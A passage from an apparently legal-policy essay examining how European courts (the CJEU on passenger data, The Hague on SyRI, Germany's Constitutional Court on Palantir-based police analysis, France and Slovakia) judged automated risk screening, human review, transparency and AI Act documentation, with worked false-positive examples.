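It also reasoned, apart from the wording, that because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a hit. This could make the individual review redundant. It could also deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court, because they could not show that the result was discriminatory.

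If an officer knows that the program flagged a passenger because of a suspicious travel agency and a strange route, the officer can look for an innocent explanation of both. Without those reasons, the officer has to investigate the passenger from scratch or trust the program. The Court had just made the system's suitability depend on officers being able to filter out errors, so it could hardly accept software that prevented them from doing so.

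Scholars disagree about how far the exclusion reaches. The literal ban might not cover a model that learns from old records and then stays fixed until an official approves an update, because it would not change its own criteria without human review. Officers could still find such a model as hard to understand as one that updates itself. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, regards the ruling as a de facto ban on machine learning to the extent that the technology leaves people without an effective remedy. She contrasts this with a more cautious reading by the legal scholar Christian Thönnes, who sees a qualified prohibition and fears that authorities will look for "the right AI" to get around it. She doubts they would find it easily, because it is still difficult to make such models transparent enough for legal purposes.

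The Court's reasoning seems to depend on whether the officer and the judge can find out why the system produced a hit. If so, a fixed model with visible weights, like the one Allegheny County uses for child welfare, is more likely to be acceptable than a fixed neural network, though the Court ruled on neither. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has since cited the judgment in a case about police data analysis.

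### What the reviewer must do

The Court of Justice set out what review by "non-automated means" requires. National law must contain clear and precise rules to guide the officers, and each unit must set objective criteria for the review itself. Officers must use these to check whether the passenger may really be involved in a relevant offence and whether the result is discriminatory. They may pass the hit on only if they find grounds for reasonable suspicion. The unit must document all its processing, including the individual review, so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the officer's result differs from the software's, the receiving authority must give preference to the officer's. The Court also required member states to give the units enough staff and equipment.

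The software's criteria must also take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, and the unit must regularly revise them based on experience to reduce false positives. Reviewers' decisions could therefore improve the system, provided somebody collects them and identifies which criteria keep producing errors.

These rules favour the passenger in that officers in a Passenger Information Unit need grounds to pass on a hit but not to drop one. An overworked officer therefore has less reason to defer to the automated result.

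The judges left the content of the review criteria to the member states. Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula criticise this in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023). They find it unclear how officers are supposed to engage with the software's output, and doubt that officers can do so meaningfully while facing thousands of false matches.

### What passengers and judges may see

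Even with human review, a court that examines a decision against a passenger must be able to see all the grounds and evidence, including the preset criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must also be able to see them at that point, except where State security is under threat.

Passengers are entitled to less information before a case reaches court. Authorities need not reveal the criteria, but they must make sure the passenger can understand how the criteria and programs work, and so decide whether to sue. The same applies to the criteria officers use in their review. Kuşkonmaz argues that authorities must explain how the system reached the particular decision, not just describe the system in general. She infers this duty from the Court's reliance on an earlier case about visa refusals.

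A passenger can use these rights only if she knows that the software flagged her. If customs officers stop her at the airport, she may well assume the check was random. Thönnes and Vavoula think the judgment implies a duty to notify passengers once an officer has confirmed a hit, but the directive and most of the national laws do not expressly impose one. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) calls for comprehensive information to passengers and courts, and for clear rules on when authorities may withhold it.

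### What a high rejection rate proves

Officers in these units rejected more than four hits in five, so they are not simply accepting what the system flags. The bank in SCHUFA, by contrast, refused almost every applicant with a low score. The officers' high rejection rate is good evidence that they filter out many errors.

The rejection rate does not measure how many offenders the software missed among the 99.41% of passengers it did not flag in 2019. The Court mentioned possible false negatives but had no figure for them.

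It also does not show how many errors got past the officers. EDRi has published an example in which a system flags 10,098 people, of whom only 99 are terrorists. The numbers fit a population of one million that includes 100 terrorists, and a test that classifies 99% of each group correctly. Fewer than one hit in a hundred is right because terrorists are so rare. Even if officers did very well, recognising 95% of the innocent people and passing on all the terrorists, they would still send the police about 500 innocent people along with the 99 terrorists. They would have dropped 94% of the hits, more than the real units did, but five out of six people who reached the police would be innocent.

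The example fits searches using preset criteria better than searches for a named fugitive, where a passport can settle whether the match is right. The EU's percentages combine both kinds of search. Judging how well the officers do would require knowing what happened to the 0.11% of passengers whose cases they passed on. The directive requires member states to count the people identified for further examination, but not how many of them turned out to be involved in a crime.

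The Court therefore had evidence that reviewers rejected many hits, but little evidence that they rejected the right ones. It also did not say how many false positives would be too many, although Forget reports that the judge in charge of preparing the case raised the problem at the hearing. If review can make a system proportionate when five out of six hits are wrong, it is not obvious why it could not do the same when 99 out of 100 are wrong, as long as officers have time to check them.

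#### Evidence that the system works

The European Commission relied largely on case studies from national authorities to show that screening catches offenders. In one, officers arrested a passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin. The police had not known of the passenger, but the booking matched criteria that a unit had developed after arresting other smugglers. In another, the records showed three children flying out of Europe unaccompanied, and the authorities at their destination found that the man waiting for them was a convicted sex offender.

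The European Data Protection Board objected that the Commission's thirteen case studies could not establish in general that the system was necessary and proportionate, because the Commission had not disclosed their detailed circumstances. Despite such criticism, the Commission's representative, Rob Rozenburg, told members of the European Parliament that the directive had definitely proved its worth, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*.

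The best defence of the Court is that suitability requires only that a measure contribute to its aim, and a few genuine arrests show that this one does. Any search for rare offenders will produce mostly false hits, and a false hit does limited harm if an officer reads a booking record and closes the case. The Commission adds that passenger records are usually one of several pieces of evidence, so their effect is hard to isolate.

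This is persuasive on suitability but much less so on necessity. A handful of successes cannot show that screening everyone achieves more than a narrower search would, and a false hit does little harm only if the officer recognises it as false. The Court's conditions on review are sensible, but they cannot provide the missing evidence of necessity.

#### Discrimination that no single file reveals

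The directive forbids criteria based on ethnic origin, religion and other sensitive characteristics. The Court extended the ban to neutral-looking criteria that put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage, and it told reviewers to exclude discriminatory results.

Reviewers may struggle to do this. If a criterion flags customers of a travel agency used mostly by one minority, each hit may look reasonable on its own. The pattern emerges only when someone compares the passengers the system flags with those it doesn't. The units' systems filter out sensitive data, which keeps ethnicity out of the criteria but also makes this comparison harder.

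Thönnes and Vavoula, citing studies of selective adherence, also warn that people may accept a machine's advice more readily when it agrees with their stereotypes. An officer could then reject most hits but still be too quick to confirm those on members of a distrusted minority, and the high overall rejection rate would hide the bias. This bias is harder to detect than a general habit of deferring to the software, especially if the police who receive the case share it.

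The Court also provided for checks by the unit's data protection officer, who must have access to the criteria and databases, and by the national supervisory authority, which can audit them. Both can look for patterns that a reviewer with a single file would miss. But when the European Commission examined national laws in 2020, four member states had not correctly adopted the ban on discriminatory or sensitive criteria.

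### How member states have applied the ruling

Belgium's Constitutional Court applied the judgment in October 2023. It annulled parts of the Belgian law, barred the unit from using self-learning systems that can change the assessment without human control, and required independent authorisation before other authorities can access the data. But it was lenient about the level of terrorist threat required. Forget explains that the court accepted a "medium" threat, level two of four, as enough to justify screening all flights within the EU and other means of transport. It cited Belgium's small territory, easily crossed borders and many international institutions, all permanent features of the country.

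Parliament amended the law in May 2024. An independent body must now reassess the threat, but only every three years. The threat also justifies keeping all passengers' data for five years. By January 2025 the association was drafting a new challenge.

The administrative court in Wiesbaden, Germany, which had also referred the SCHUFA case, found the Federal Criminal Police Office's screening of passengers unlawful, according to heise online's *Council agrees*. In the second part of their article, Thönnes and Vavoula report that the court told the legislature to reform the law and would not leave it entirely to the unit to put the ruling into practice. A unit that writes its own rules for human review also sets the standard by which others will judge its work.

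In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board noted that some member states had begun to adapt, but found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the EU. It also warned authorities not to rely only on the final review. Before running a screening, the Board said, they should have facts that support a link between it and a relevant offence, and a police officer's subjective expectation is not enough.

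### Later border systems

Two EU regulations adopted since the ruling are meant to improve the data that go into the software. They govern advance passenger information, mainly the passport details that airlines collect at check-in, and one of them allows authorities to use this information against terrorism and serious crime. The European Commission explained in 2020 that many of the matches officers were checking by hand would not arise if the data included dates of birth. For mistaken identity, better data could spare more passengers a false hit than more careful review would. Better data help much less when a passenger's identity is certain but their innocent journey resembles a smuggler's.

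The two-stage design also appears in the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which the EU created by regulation in 2018. It covers travellers who don't need a visa but must apply for permission before their trip. Software compares each application with databases and with risk indicators for security, illegal immigration and epidemics. A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, verifies any hit and forwards it to a national unit, which assesses the risk and decides on the application.

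Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that ETIAS meets the standards of the judgment. The regulation requires the central unit to "verify" a hit and the national unit to "assess" it, but gives no clear criteria for either. Frontex is responsible for the screening rules, so national officials may not know how they work. Refused applicants learn little more. The standard form has a free-text field for the facts behind the decision, but EU rules do not specify how much an official must write in it.

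## Courts that count secrecy against the state

The Court of Justice upheld passenger screening partly because officers could check what the software flagged. Courts reviewing proportionality can also count a system's secrecy against the government. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague found the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, unlawful because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

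### SyRI: a risk model the judges could not see

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), linked records from municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other public bodies to find people worth investigating for fraud. The law listed 17 categories of data the system could use, including tax, employment and housing records, and the judges remarked that it was hard to imagine personal data that fell outside them.

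The software gave a case points for each risk indicator it matched, with more points for less likely indicators. One of the few published examples of an indicator was a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year. A case that reached a fixed threshold became a potential hit. Analysts at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate then examined the data, looked for false positives and false negatives, and decided whether to file a risk report. A report could stay in a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned.

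Civil rights groups, a trade union and two individuals took the government to court. They described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, a form of machine learning based on many-layered neural networks. The government replied that SyRI compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. The Hague District Court wrote in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it could not assess this account, because the government had not disclosed the risk model, the indicators or any other information the court could objectively verify. The government feared that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew the indicators. The judges accepted as a working assumption that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law allowed it.

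The judges tested the SyRI law against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from EU law. Article 8 protects private life and allows a state to interfere with it only on a legal basis and where this is necessary in a democratic society. By the government's figures, welfare fraud alone cost at least half a billion euros, and the judges agreed that this created a pressing need to act. The claimants objected that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the judges did not require advance proof that the system was effective. The law failed the test because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The judges found SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

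The judges saw two main problems with SyRI's secrecy. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the system had arrived at it, and nobody could check the model for discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the system would make biased links based on low social status or an immigrant background. Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned them in a written brief that such systems threatened the poorest in particular, according to the American Society of International Law.

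The government could point to the analysts who checked for errors before anyone filed a report. The judges found this insufficient because how the analysts made their final selection was also secret. Nobody outside the inspectorate could tell whether the analysts had worked carefully.

The court held that the law had to give insight into the indicators and the model, or at least contain other safeguards to compensate. It did not require full publication. Nor did it specify which safeguards would have been enough, but it criticised the lack of an independent review before each project. Each agency judged for itself whether its own data were necessary, and the steering group that advised on projects consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The court also distinguished SyRI from cases in which other Dutch courts had approved data matching that used limited data and objectively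 justified profiles.

The claimants won without having to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, which would have been very hard because the government held the evidence. The government did not appeal.

### Police data analysis in Germany

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a more graduated approach three years later. The state of Hesse had bought Gotham, a data-analysis program made by the US company Palantir, in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. Hesse's parliament passed a law for the platform in 2018. Hamburg copied the law a year later but never used it.

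hessenDATA combined police databases that had previously been separate. One of them was the case management system, which also holds data on witnesses, people who report crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), its judgment of 16 February 2023, 2,099 people had access to the platform and used it in around 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of these they were trying to prevent offences as a precaution, and only this use was before the court. The Hessian interior ministry told the judges that nobody in the case management system was "uninvolved", since the police had recorded something about each of them.

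The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the aim, suitability and necessity of the laws. According to its press release on the case, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the state governments had shown that police faced ever larger and more varied streams of data, and that no milder method would have been equally effective. But the laws failed the last step of the proportionality test.

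For this step, the judges set stricter conditions for using an analysis the more severely it intrudes on people's control over their data.

| Severity of the intrusion | When police may run the analysis |
|---|---|
| Serious | Against an identifiable danger to particularly weighty interests, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious | Against an identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or to protect particularly weighty interests at an earlier stage |
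| No deeper insight than officers could realistically gain by hand | Within the existing rules on the purposes for which police may use the data |

An "identifiable danger" must be based on specific facts, not on general police experience alone. The facts must indicate what kind of incident might happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved.

The severity of the intrusion depends mainly on the amount and type of data and on the methods of analysis. To assess the methods, the judges considered how much the software can reveal about a person, how often it errs, how likely it is to discriminate, and how hard it is to check the connections it makes. A system that nobody can check is therefore more intrusive and needs a stronger justification than a transparent one that uses the same data.

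Legislators can reduce the severity by restricting the system. They can exclude biometric data or social media, for example, or require officers to add files by hand. They can also limit how many matching steps the software may take before a human must prompt it again. Officers then take part in the analysis itself, whereas the analysts in SyRI became involved after the software had produced its hits.

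The laws in Hesse and Hamburg contained almost none of these restrictions, so they had to meet the strictest conditions. Both allowed analysis to prevent a long list of offences without requiring an identifiable danger. The court declared Hamburg's provision void. It let Hesse continue until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but only if officers suspected a particularly serious offence, expected similar offences that would endanger life or the state, and left out data from phone tapping and similar measures.

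### Self-learning systems and outside software

An officer can repeat a simple cross-check by looking up the same name in the same database. The judges treated self-learning systems as potentially much more intrusive because such systems can refine the profiles that police use, create new ones and assess how dangerous a person is. As a system learns, it can move away from what its programmers wrote, and its results become harder to check. The judges cited the EU passenger-data ruling on this point.

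The German judges drew a milder conclusion than the Court of Justice had. German police may use self-learning systems if special procedural safeguards make up for the reduced ability to check them. But if legislators want to let police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, they must expressly rule out such systems. The judges added that fixed programs can also be too complex for users to follow, and required a protective legal framework for those programs as well.

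Software from private companies or foreign states also creates a risk that outsiders could access or manipulate police data unnoticed. Human review offers little protection here, since a hit based on a manipulated record may look like any other. In *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, former federal data protection commissioner Kelber (2026) goes further than the judges did, arguing that programs like Palantir's shift power from the democratically controlled state to private firms. Kelber calls for open systems that independent bodies can inspect and that are subject only to European law.

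### Written reasons, published criteria and error rates

The judges considered it essential for oversight that officers record, in each case, why they are analysing particular data to prevent particular offences. An officer can do this without understanding the software, and an inspector can judge the explanation without seeing the code. However, the explanation covers only the decision to run a search and does not show whether a connection the software found is real.

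The judges called publication a way to compensate for the lack of judicial review. Courts normally make a vague police power more precise over time by ruling on challenges to individual measures. This doesn't work for covert data analysis, because the people affected usually never learn of it and so cannot sue. Legislators who leave details to the police must therefore require them to set general criteria for the analyses, document the criteria reliably and publish them. These criteria limit the police's freedom to improvise and give data protection officers a standard for checking individual analyses. Because there may be so many analyses, the officers can check a random sample.

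Publishing the criteria replaces only part of what a court would do. It lets lawyers and journalists criticise them, but a witness to a traffic accident still won't learn that the police have analysed her data, and she can't have a mistake corrected.

The judges were less definite about error rates. They wrote that complex forms of data matching produce many errors and need safeguards, which "may require" legislation to ensure the state monitors the software's performance over time. They did not specify the safeguards because they had declared the complaints about transparency and oversight inadmissible. The passage is therefore weaker than the rest of the judgment, even though a reviewer with a single file lacks information about error rates most of all.

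### The new laws and the pending complaints

Dirk Peglow, chairman of an association of German detectives, responded to the judgment by urging the states to pass rules that comply with the constitution as quickly as possible. He complained that officers were fighting criminal and terrorist networks with methods from 20 years ago.

Bäuerle (2026) describes in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* how the states responded with a wave of new laws. Bäuerle notes that the court had not rejected data analysis as such but had asked for improvements, as in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the security authorities' information powers. In *KI für alle*, Jennissen (2026) found that by September 2026 nearly all the newer police laws and drafts included powers for complex data analysis.

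Several of these laws allow more than the old ones seemed to. North Rhine-Westphalia, which also uses Gotham, amended its police law in late 2025 to permit self-learning systems and the training of AI on police data. The state's data protection commissioner, Bettina Gayk, doubts that the law is constitutional. According to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse in NRW*, she recalled that when the state first introduced data analysis, supporters of data analysis had stressed that the intrusion was mild because no AI was involved.

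Hesse rewrote its law in 2023 and lifted restrictions on AI in December 2024. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation that helped bring the first case, considers the new law unconstitutional too. According to its *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, GFF filed another complaint in June 2024, arguing that the legislature had left essential rules to the police.

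A second complaint concerns Bavaria, where the police used Palantir's software for at least a year without a legal basis. GFF's *Black box Palantir* explains that the state created that basis only after data protection officers objected. The eight complainants include a criminal defence lawyer and members of a football fan group. They argue that the Bavarian law allows analysis before any danger exists and offers no guarantee against software errors.

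Both complaints were still pending before the Federal Constitutional Court in September 2026. In February 2026 the court declined to hear an older complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia, but the state's law had changed in the meantime, so little can be inferred about the new version. In *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (Eickstädt and Kurz, 2026), Franziska Görlitz, who coordinates the GFF's cases, says the court sent the Hessian complaint to the other parties and to experts in 2026. She hopes for a decision on the use of AI in particular, because the court did not need to address it in much detail in its 2023 judgment.

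Meanwhile, Baden-Württemberg planned to use Gotham as an interim solution until a European product is ready, according to its Landtag. In April 2026 the federal cabinet approved drafts that would let the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police analyse large datasets with AI. According to Dr. Web's *Palantir in fünf Bundesländern* (2026), critics object that the drafts do not require a human to check the results. In a reply published by the Bundestag, the federal government wrote that it had not yet decided which software to buy.

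Legal scholars find that the new laws make poor use of the 2023 judgment. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, cannot see why legislators have made so little use of the methods the court gave them for reducing the intrusion, especially choosing which databases to include. Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that the laws fail even before anyone runs an analysis, because they let police permanently merge data on suspects, victims and witnesses without adequate limits on storage. An expert statement to Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, criticises legislators for mostly copying the court's limits into their statutes afterwards.

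In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) expects these tools to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act in most cases, which would add duties. But platforms already in use may have until August 2030 to comply, so for the next few years constitutional law will probably constrain them more than the Act does.

### France and Slovakia

In June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection bill before it became law (decision 2018-765 DC). The bill let the administration make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. Senators objected that self-learning programs could end up setting the rules instead of the responsible authorities.

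The Council upheld the bill because of the conditions attached to it. The administration must state in each automated decision that an algorithm produced it, and must explain the algorithm's main rules to anyone who asks. If it cannot explain them without revealing protected secrets, such as those about public security or the detection of offences, it may not base a decision solely on the algorithm. Officials who handle appeals within the administration may not rely on the algorithm alone either.

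The bill also required the administration to master the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it had processed the case. The Council concluded from this that an algorithm that can revise its own rules may not be the sole basis for a decision unless the administration controls and validates the changes.

This gives agencies a clear choice between explaining the algorithm and involving an official. However, it applies only to decisions based *solely* on an algorithm. An agency could keep a fraud model secret and have an official sign each decision, and nominal review would again be the easier option.

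Since 2019, Slovak law has required businesses to connect their cash registers to eKasa, an online system that sends data on each receipt to the tax authority. To support officials' decisions, the authority could use these data to assess how likely a business was to break tax rules. Members of parliament challenged the law, and in November 2021 Slovakia's Constitutional Court found that it did not contain enough safeguards.

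The Slovak judges accepted that the tax authority may use modern technology, but warned against a state in which nobody can explain decisions or is responsible for them. They required that people be able to learn that an automated assessment exists, what it covers and how it may affect them. People must also have a way to defend themselves against errors. Because individuals can't detect systematic faults, the judges also called for independent supervision of the system's quality before and during its use. An inspector who compares many risk scores with tax audit results could discover that the model keeps flagging honest restaurants.

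### What the courts accepted instead of full disclosure

These four courts differed in what information they wanted and who would receive it, but none required source code to be published.

The Dutch judges wanted enough insight into the indicators and the model to test the government's claims, and left the legislature to design an alternative. This protects against a government that simply asks for trust, but it offers little guidance on how to write a better law. The German judges offered much more. They would let a legislature reserve a powerful, opaque tool for grave dangers or use a simpler one more widely, with documentation and oversight required in both cases.

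The French approach gives individuals the most, because they can demand an explanation of their own case. It suits tax and benefit calculations, where the administration has little reason to hide its rules, better than policing, where people who do not know that the police have analysed their data cannot ask for an explanation. For policing, the German rule on published criteria and the Slovak rule on independent supervision are more useful, since neither requires the person affected to act first.

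Human review is not enough by itself under any of these approaches. The French Council came closest to relying on it, because involving an official lets an agency avoid the ban on secret algorithms. In The Hague, the government lost even though it had human analysts.

### The objection that judges only assess rules on paper

Judges in these cases examined what a statute allowed rather than how the software behaved. Hesse and Hamburg argued that the police did not use all their legal powers and that the technology for unlimited analysis did not exist, but the German judges answered that the severity of an intrusion depends on what is legally possible. A court can therefore reject a carefully run system because its statute is vague, and it could also approve an unreliable one that has a well-written statute.

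In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) point out that two technically very different systems could both comply with the new Hessian law, so its text may reveal little about the system in use. They wrote the submission for the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers that supports the complaint against Bavaria. The software's configuration, training and updates, along with decisions by Palantir, determine how it weights a connection and what score it needs for a hit. The law requires methods that are reliable and largely free of discrimination, but the police have to log only who uses the platform, not how it processes data internally. Without a record of that processing, neither the police nor a court could reconstruct how a particular result came about.

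Examining the software itself is not an easy alternative. Kurz and colleagues report that a Fraunhofer institute examined Bavaria's Palantir software in 2023 at a cost of €430,000. The institute gave no estimate of how often the system produces false hits, and updates have probably changed the software significantly since then.

The German judges looked at the statute because they had no individual file or disputed hit to examine. As Görlitz explains, people can complain directly about a surveillance law because they may never find out that the police have used it on them. If the judges had required evidence of an actual error, secrecy would have protected the law from review.

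Judging a law by the most intrusive use it permits also makes sense because it gives legislators a reason to write down the limits that the police say they observe. Later events suggest that trusting current practice to continue would have been unwise. North Rhine-Westphalia began without AI and later permitted it, and Hesse, which rewrote its law in 2023, lifted its own restrictions in December 2024.

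These replies justify reading the statute closely, but they do not show whether a system works. Jennissen describes cameras in Mannheim and Hamburg whose software looks for movements such as punches and kicks. When it raises an alarm, someone views the scene again before deciding whether to send officers. Of more than 1,400 alarms, the police classed only 11 as relevant, and only one led to criminal proceedings. Nobody could have predicted these figures from the text of a police law; they exist because the police recorded the alarms and their outcomes. A court can require such records even if it never examines the software. In 2023 the German judges suggested that the state might have to monitor performance, and the complaints against Hesse and Bavaria give them an opportunity to require it.

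## What reviewing officials learn from the builder's documentation

A record of a system's errors helps a reviewing official only if she receives it. She learns about the software from her agency, which learned most of what it knows from the supplier, which may have bought the underlying model from another company. Each organization shortens the account before passing it on.

### From the developer to the case file

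The developer's staff know the most, because they chose what the model should predict, which records to train it on and which errors to tolerate. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to record much of this in technical documentation. Under *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, providers must explain the system's general logic, the assumptions behind the main design choices, what the system optimises for and how much its different parameters matter. They must also describe the origin, labelling and cleaning of the training data. The documentation must include signed and dated test reports, the tests for discriminatory effects, and the system's accuracy for specific groups of people.

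An official who read all this would know a good deal about when to distrust a hit, but providers write it for national authorities and notified bodies, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*. Notified bodies are the organisations that assess whether products comply with EU law. Small and medium-sized firms, and since the 2026 amendment somewhat larger ones, may use a simplified form. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) notes that providers of the relevant systems on the Annex III list assess their own compliance. An authority may therefore not see the documentation until something has gone wrong.

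The agency that uses the system receives the instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, the metrics used to test them, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which use or predictable misuse could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
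- where applicable, the system's ability to help explain its output, and information that helps the deployer interpret it;
- "when appropriate", performance for specific people or groups;
- "when appropriate", specifications for the input data and relevant information about the training and test data;
- changes that the provider had already planned when it first assessed compliance;
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation;
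- the hardware needed, the system's expected lifetime, and its maintenance and updates;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

An agency with all this would know far more than the electricity suppliers who use BOSCO. But it would not have the test logs or the reasons for the design choices, and the provider initially decides when it is "appropriate" to mention the system's performance for specific groups. Annex IV is also qualified, since its contents apply "as applicable" to the system, but it adds no separate condition for accuracy on specific groups.

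An agency can negotiate for more documentation if its staff know what to ask. Some agencies have used systems they could not examine, as Houston's school district did when a private company scored its teachers with a secret formula. Police who rely on Palantir are dependent in a related way, because its platforms shape what information authorities see, as Mühlhoff (2026) points out in *A New Operating System of the State*. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports had to negotiate for months to obtain Rotterdam's risk model for welfare recipients, which it then examined. It observed that some agencies may not understand the systems they deploy.

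Matters can get worse when a public authority buys a general-purpose model and adapts it. Yorke explains that the authority may itself become the provider and would then have to document a model that an outside company built. The UK government's template for describing such tools lets public bodies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models.

The agency also produces its own documents, but these may add little independent knowledge. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers such as the agency use the provider's instructions when they carry out the risk assessment that data protection law requires. If a regulator finds that the assessment agrees with the instructions, that may be because the assessment was based on them.

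Information about the system can also be lost inside the agency. Article 13 addresses the deployer as an organisation, and the instructions may go to the IT department or the manager who bought the system. The agency's duty to train its reviewers does not expressly include giving them the instructions. If a case appears in a caseworker's queue like any other, without reasons or a score, she may not know what the software was designed to predict.

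The case file may contain even less. If the caseworker writes only "income checked, benefit reduced", an appeals officer or judge cannot tell that a model selected the case, let alone which version. Agencies must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. Unless other law provides otherwise, that period must be at least six months, but a lawsuit can easily last longer.

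### What "about 90% accurate" leaves out

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its software catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The software classifies 8,980 claims correctly (160 frauds and 8,820 honest claims), so its accuracy is 89.8%, and a provider could truthfully call it "about 90% accurate". Of its 1,140 hits, 160 (14%) are frauds. A reviewer who knows only the accuracy figure will assume that nine in ten hits are right and expect about 1,026 frauds. Nearly all of the software's correct answers are honest claims that it left alone, which she never sees.

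Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. Software that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate here.

The mistake also affects how the reviewer judges her own work. With these numbers, a reviewer who examines five hits would find all five claims honest almost half the time. If nine hits in ten were fraudulent, that would happen only once in 100,000 times. A reviewer who believes the 90% figure therefore has good reason to think she has missed something, and may ask the claimants for more documents. Her supervisor may think she is too lenient.

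The software is still useful for deciding which claims to look at first, because a flagged claim is seven times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. But a flag is weak evidence against any particular person, and the reviewer needs to know that only about one flagged claim in seven is fraudulent. Article 13 requires the provider to state which metrics it used but largely leaves the choice of metrics to the provider. An agency can work out the figure itself if it records what careful investigations find.

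### When a correct figure misleads

An average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose that 1,000 of the honest claims come from people with irregular incomes, and that the software wrongly flags 400 of these and 580 of the other 8,800. The totals in the table and the accuracy of 89.8% stay the same. Yet an honest person with an irregular income has a 40% chance of being flagged, compared with less than 7% for everyone else who is honest. This group makes up about a tenth of the claims and more than a third of the hits. A reviewer who often sees their claims may conclude that people with irregular incomes cheat more often.

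Separate figures for each group help only if they measure the right thing. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act for prescribing no measure of fairness. They relied partly on the 2021 draft, but the current Article 13 prescribes none either. One of the measures they discuss, equalised opportunity, compares the share of real cases that a system catches in each group. Software that caught 80% of frauds among people with irregular incomes and 80% among everyone else would meet this measure, even if it flagged honest people in the first group six times as often as honest people in the second.

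Figures can also come from a population unlike the one the agency serves. If the provider tested the same software on 10,000 claims of which 20% were fraudulent, it would have caught 1,600 frauds and wrongly flagged 800 honest claims, so two in three flagged claims would have been fraudulent. When the agency uses it on claims with 2% fraud, only one in seven flagged claims is fraudulent, although accuracy rises slightly, from 88% to 89.8%. Different fraud rates might help explain why the British housing benefit algorithm did so much worse in use than in its pilot, but the published figures are not enough to tell. The provider may not know the fraud rate among an agency's claimants, and the agency may not know that this rate affects how many of the flagged claims are fraudulent.

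The instructions must describe changes to the software that the provider planned at the outset, while a description of changes over the system's whole life belongs in the technical documentation. Article 13 also requires the instructions to be correct, so a provider should presumably revise them after an important update, and somebody then has to tell the caseworkers. Yorke's own experiment shows the problem with bought-in models. It used a general model name that did not specify a dated version, so Yorke could not tell how much of the difference between the April and September runs came from changes at the provider. A new benefit rule can also make the instructions out of date, even if the software stays the same.

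Undisclosed proxies are harder for a reviewer to notice, and a reviewer cannot discount a factor she does not know about. A proxy is a seemingly neutral factor that stands in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Fortune (2024) reported that Amnesty International had worked with redacted data to examine four of the 60 algorithms that Denmark's benefits agency used to find fraud. The algorithms drew on information about residence, travel and family relationships, which Amnesty considered possible proxies for race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Annex IV requires an account of how much each parameter matters, but Article 13 does not expressly require a list of the factors.

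A reviewer can also approve a mistaken output by checking it only against the data that produced it. If a register still lists a job that the claimant left in March, the software will flag undeclared income, and the caseworker who opens the register will see the same job, so her agreement adds no evidence. Only someone who asks the employer or the claimant will find the error. The AI Act requires deployers to ensure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Data protection law separately requires the data to be accurate, but another authority often maintains the register.

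### How settings decide which cases a person sees

UK guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers and accepting the rest without review. This makes good use of scarce staff if the software can identify which outputs are uncertain. The EDPS warns that many systems cannot reliably detect when a case is beyond their capabilities, and may process an unusual case that should have gone to a person.

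Yorke tested how much this sorting depends on technical settings. Yorke used eight configurations of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort 1,200 questions from British MPs to the prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with human coders' labels. The configurations differed, for example, in whether the prompt contained sample answers or asked the model to reason before answering.

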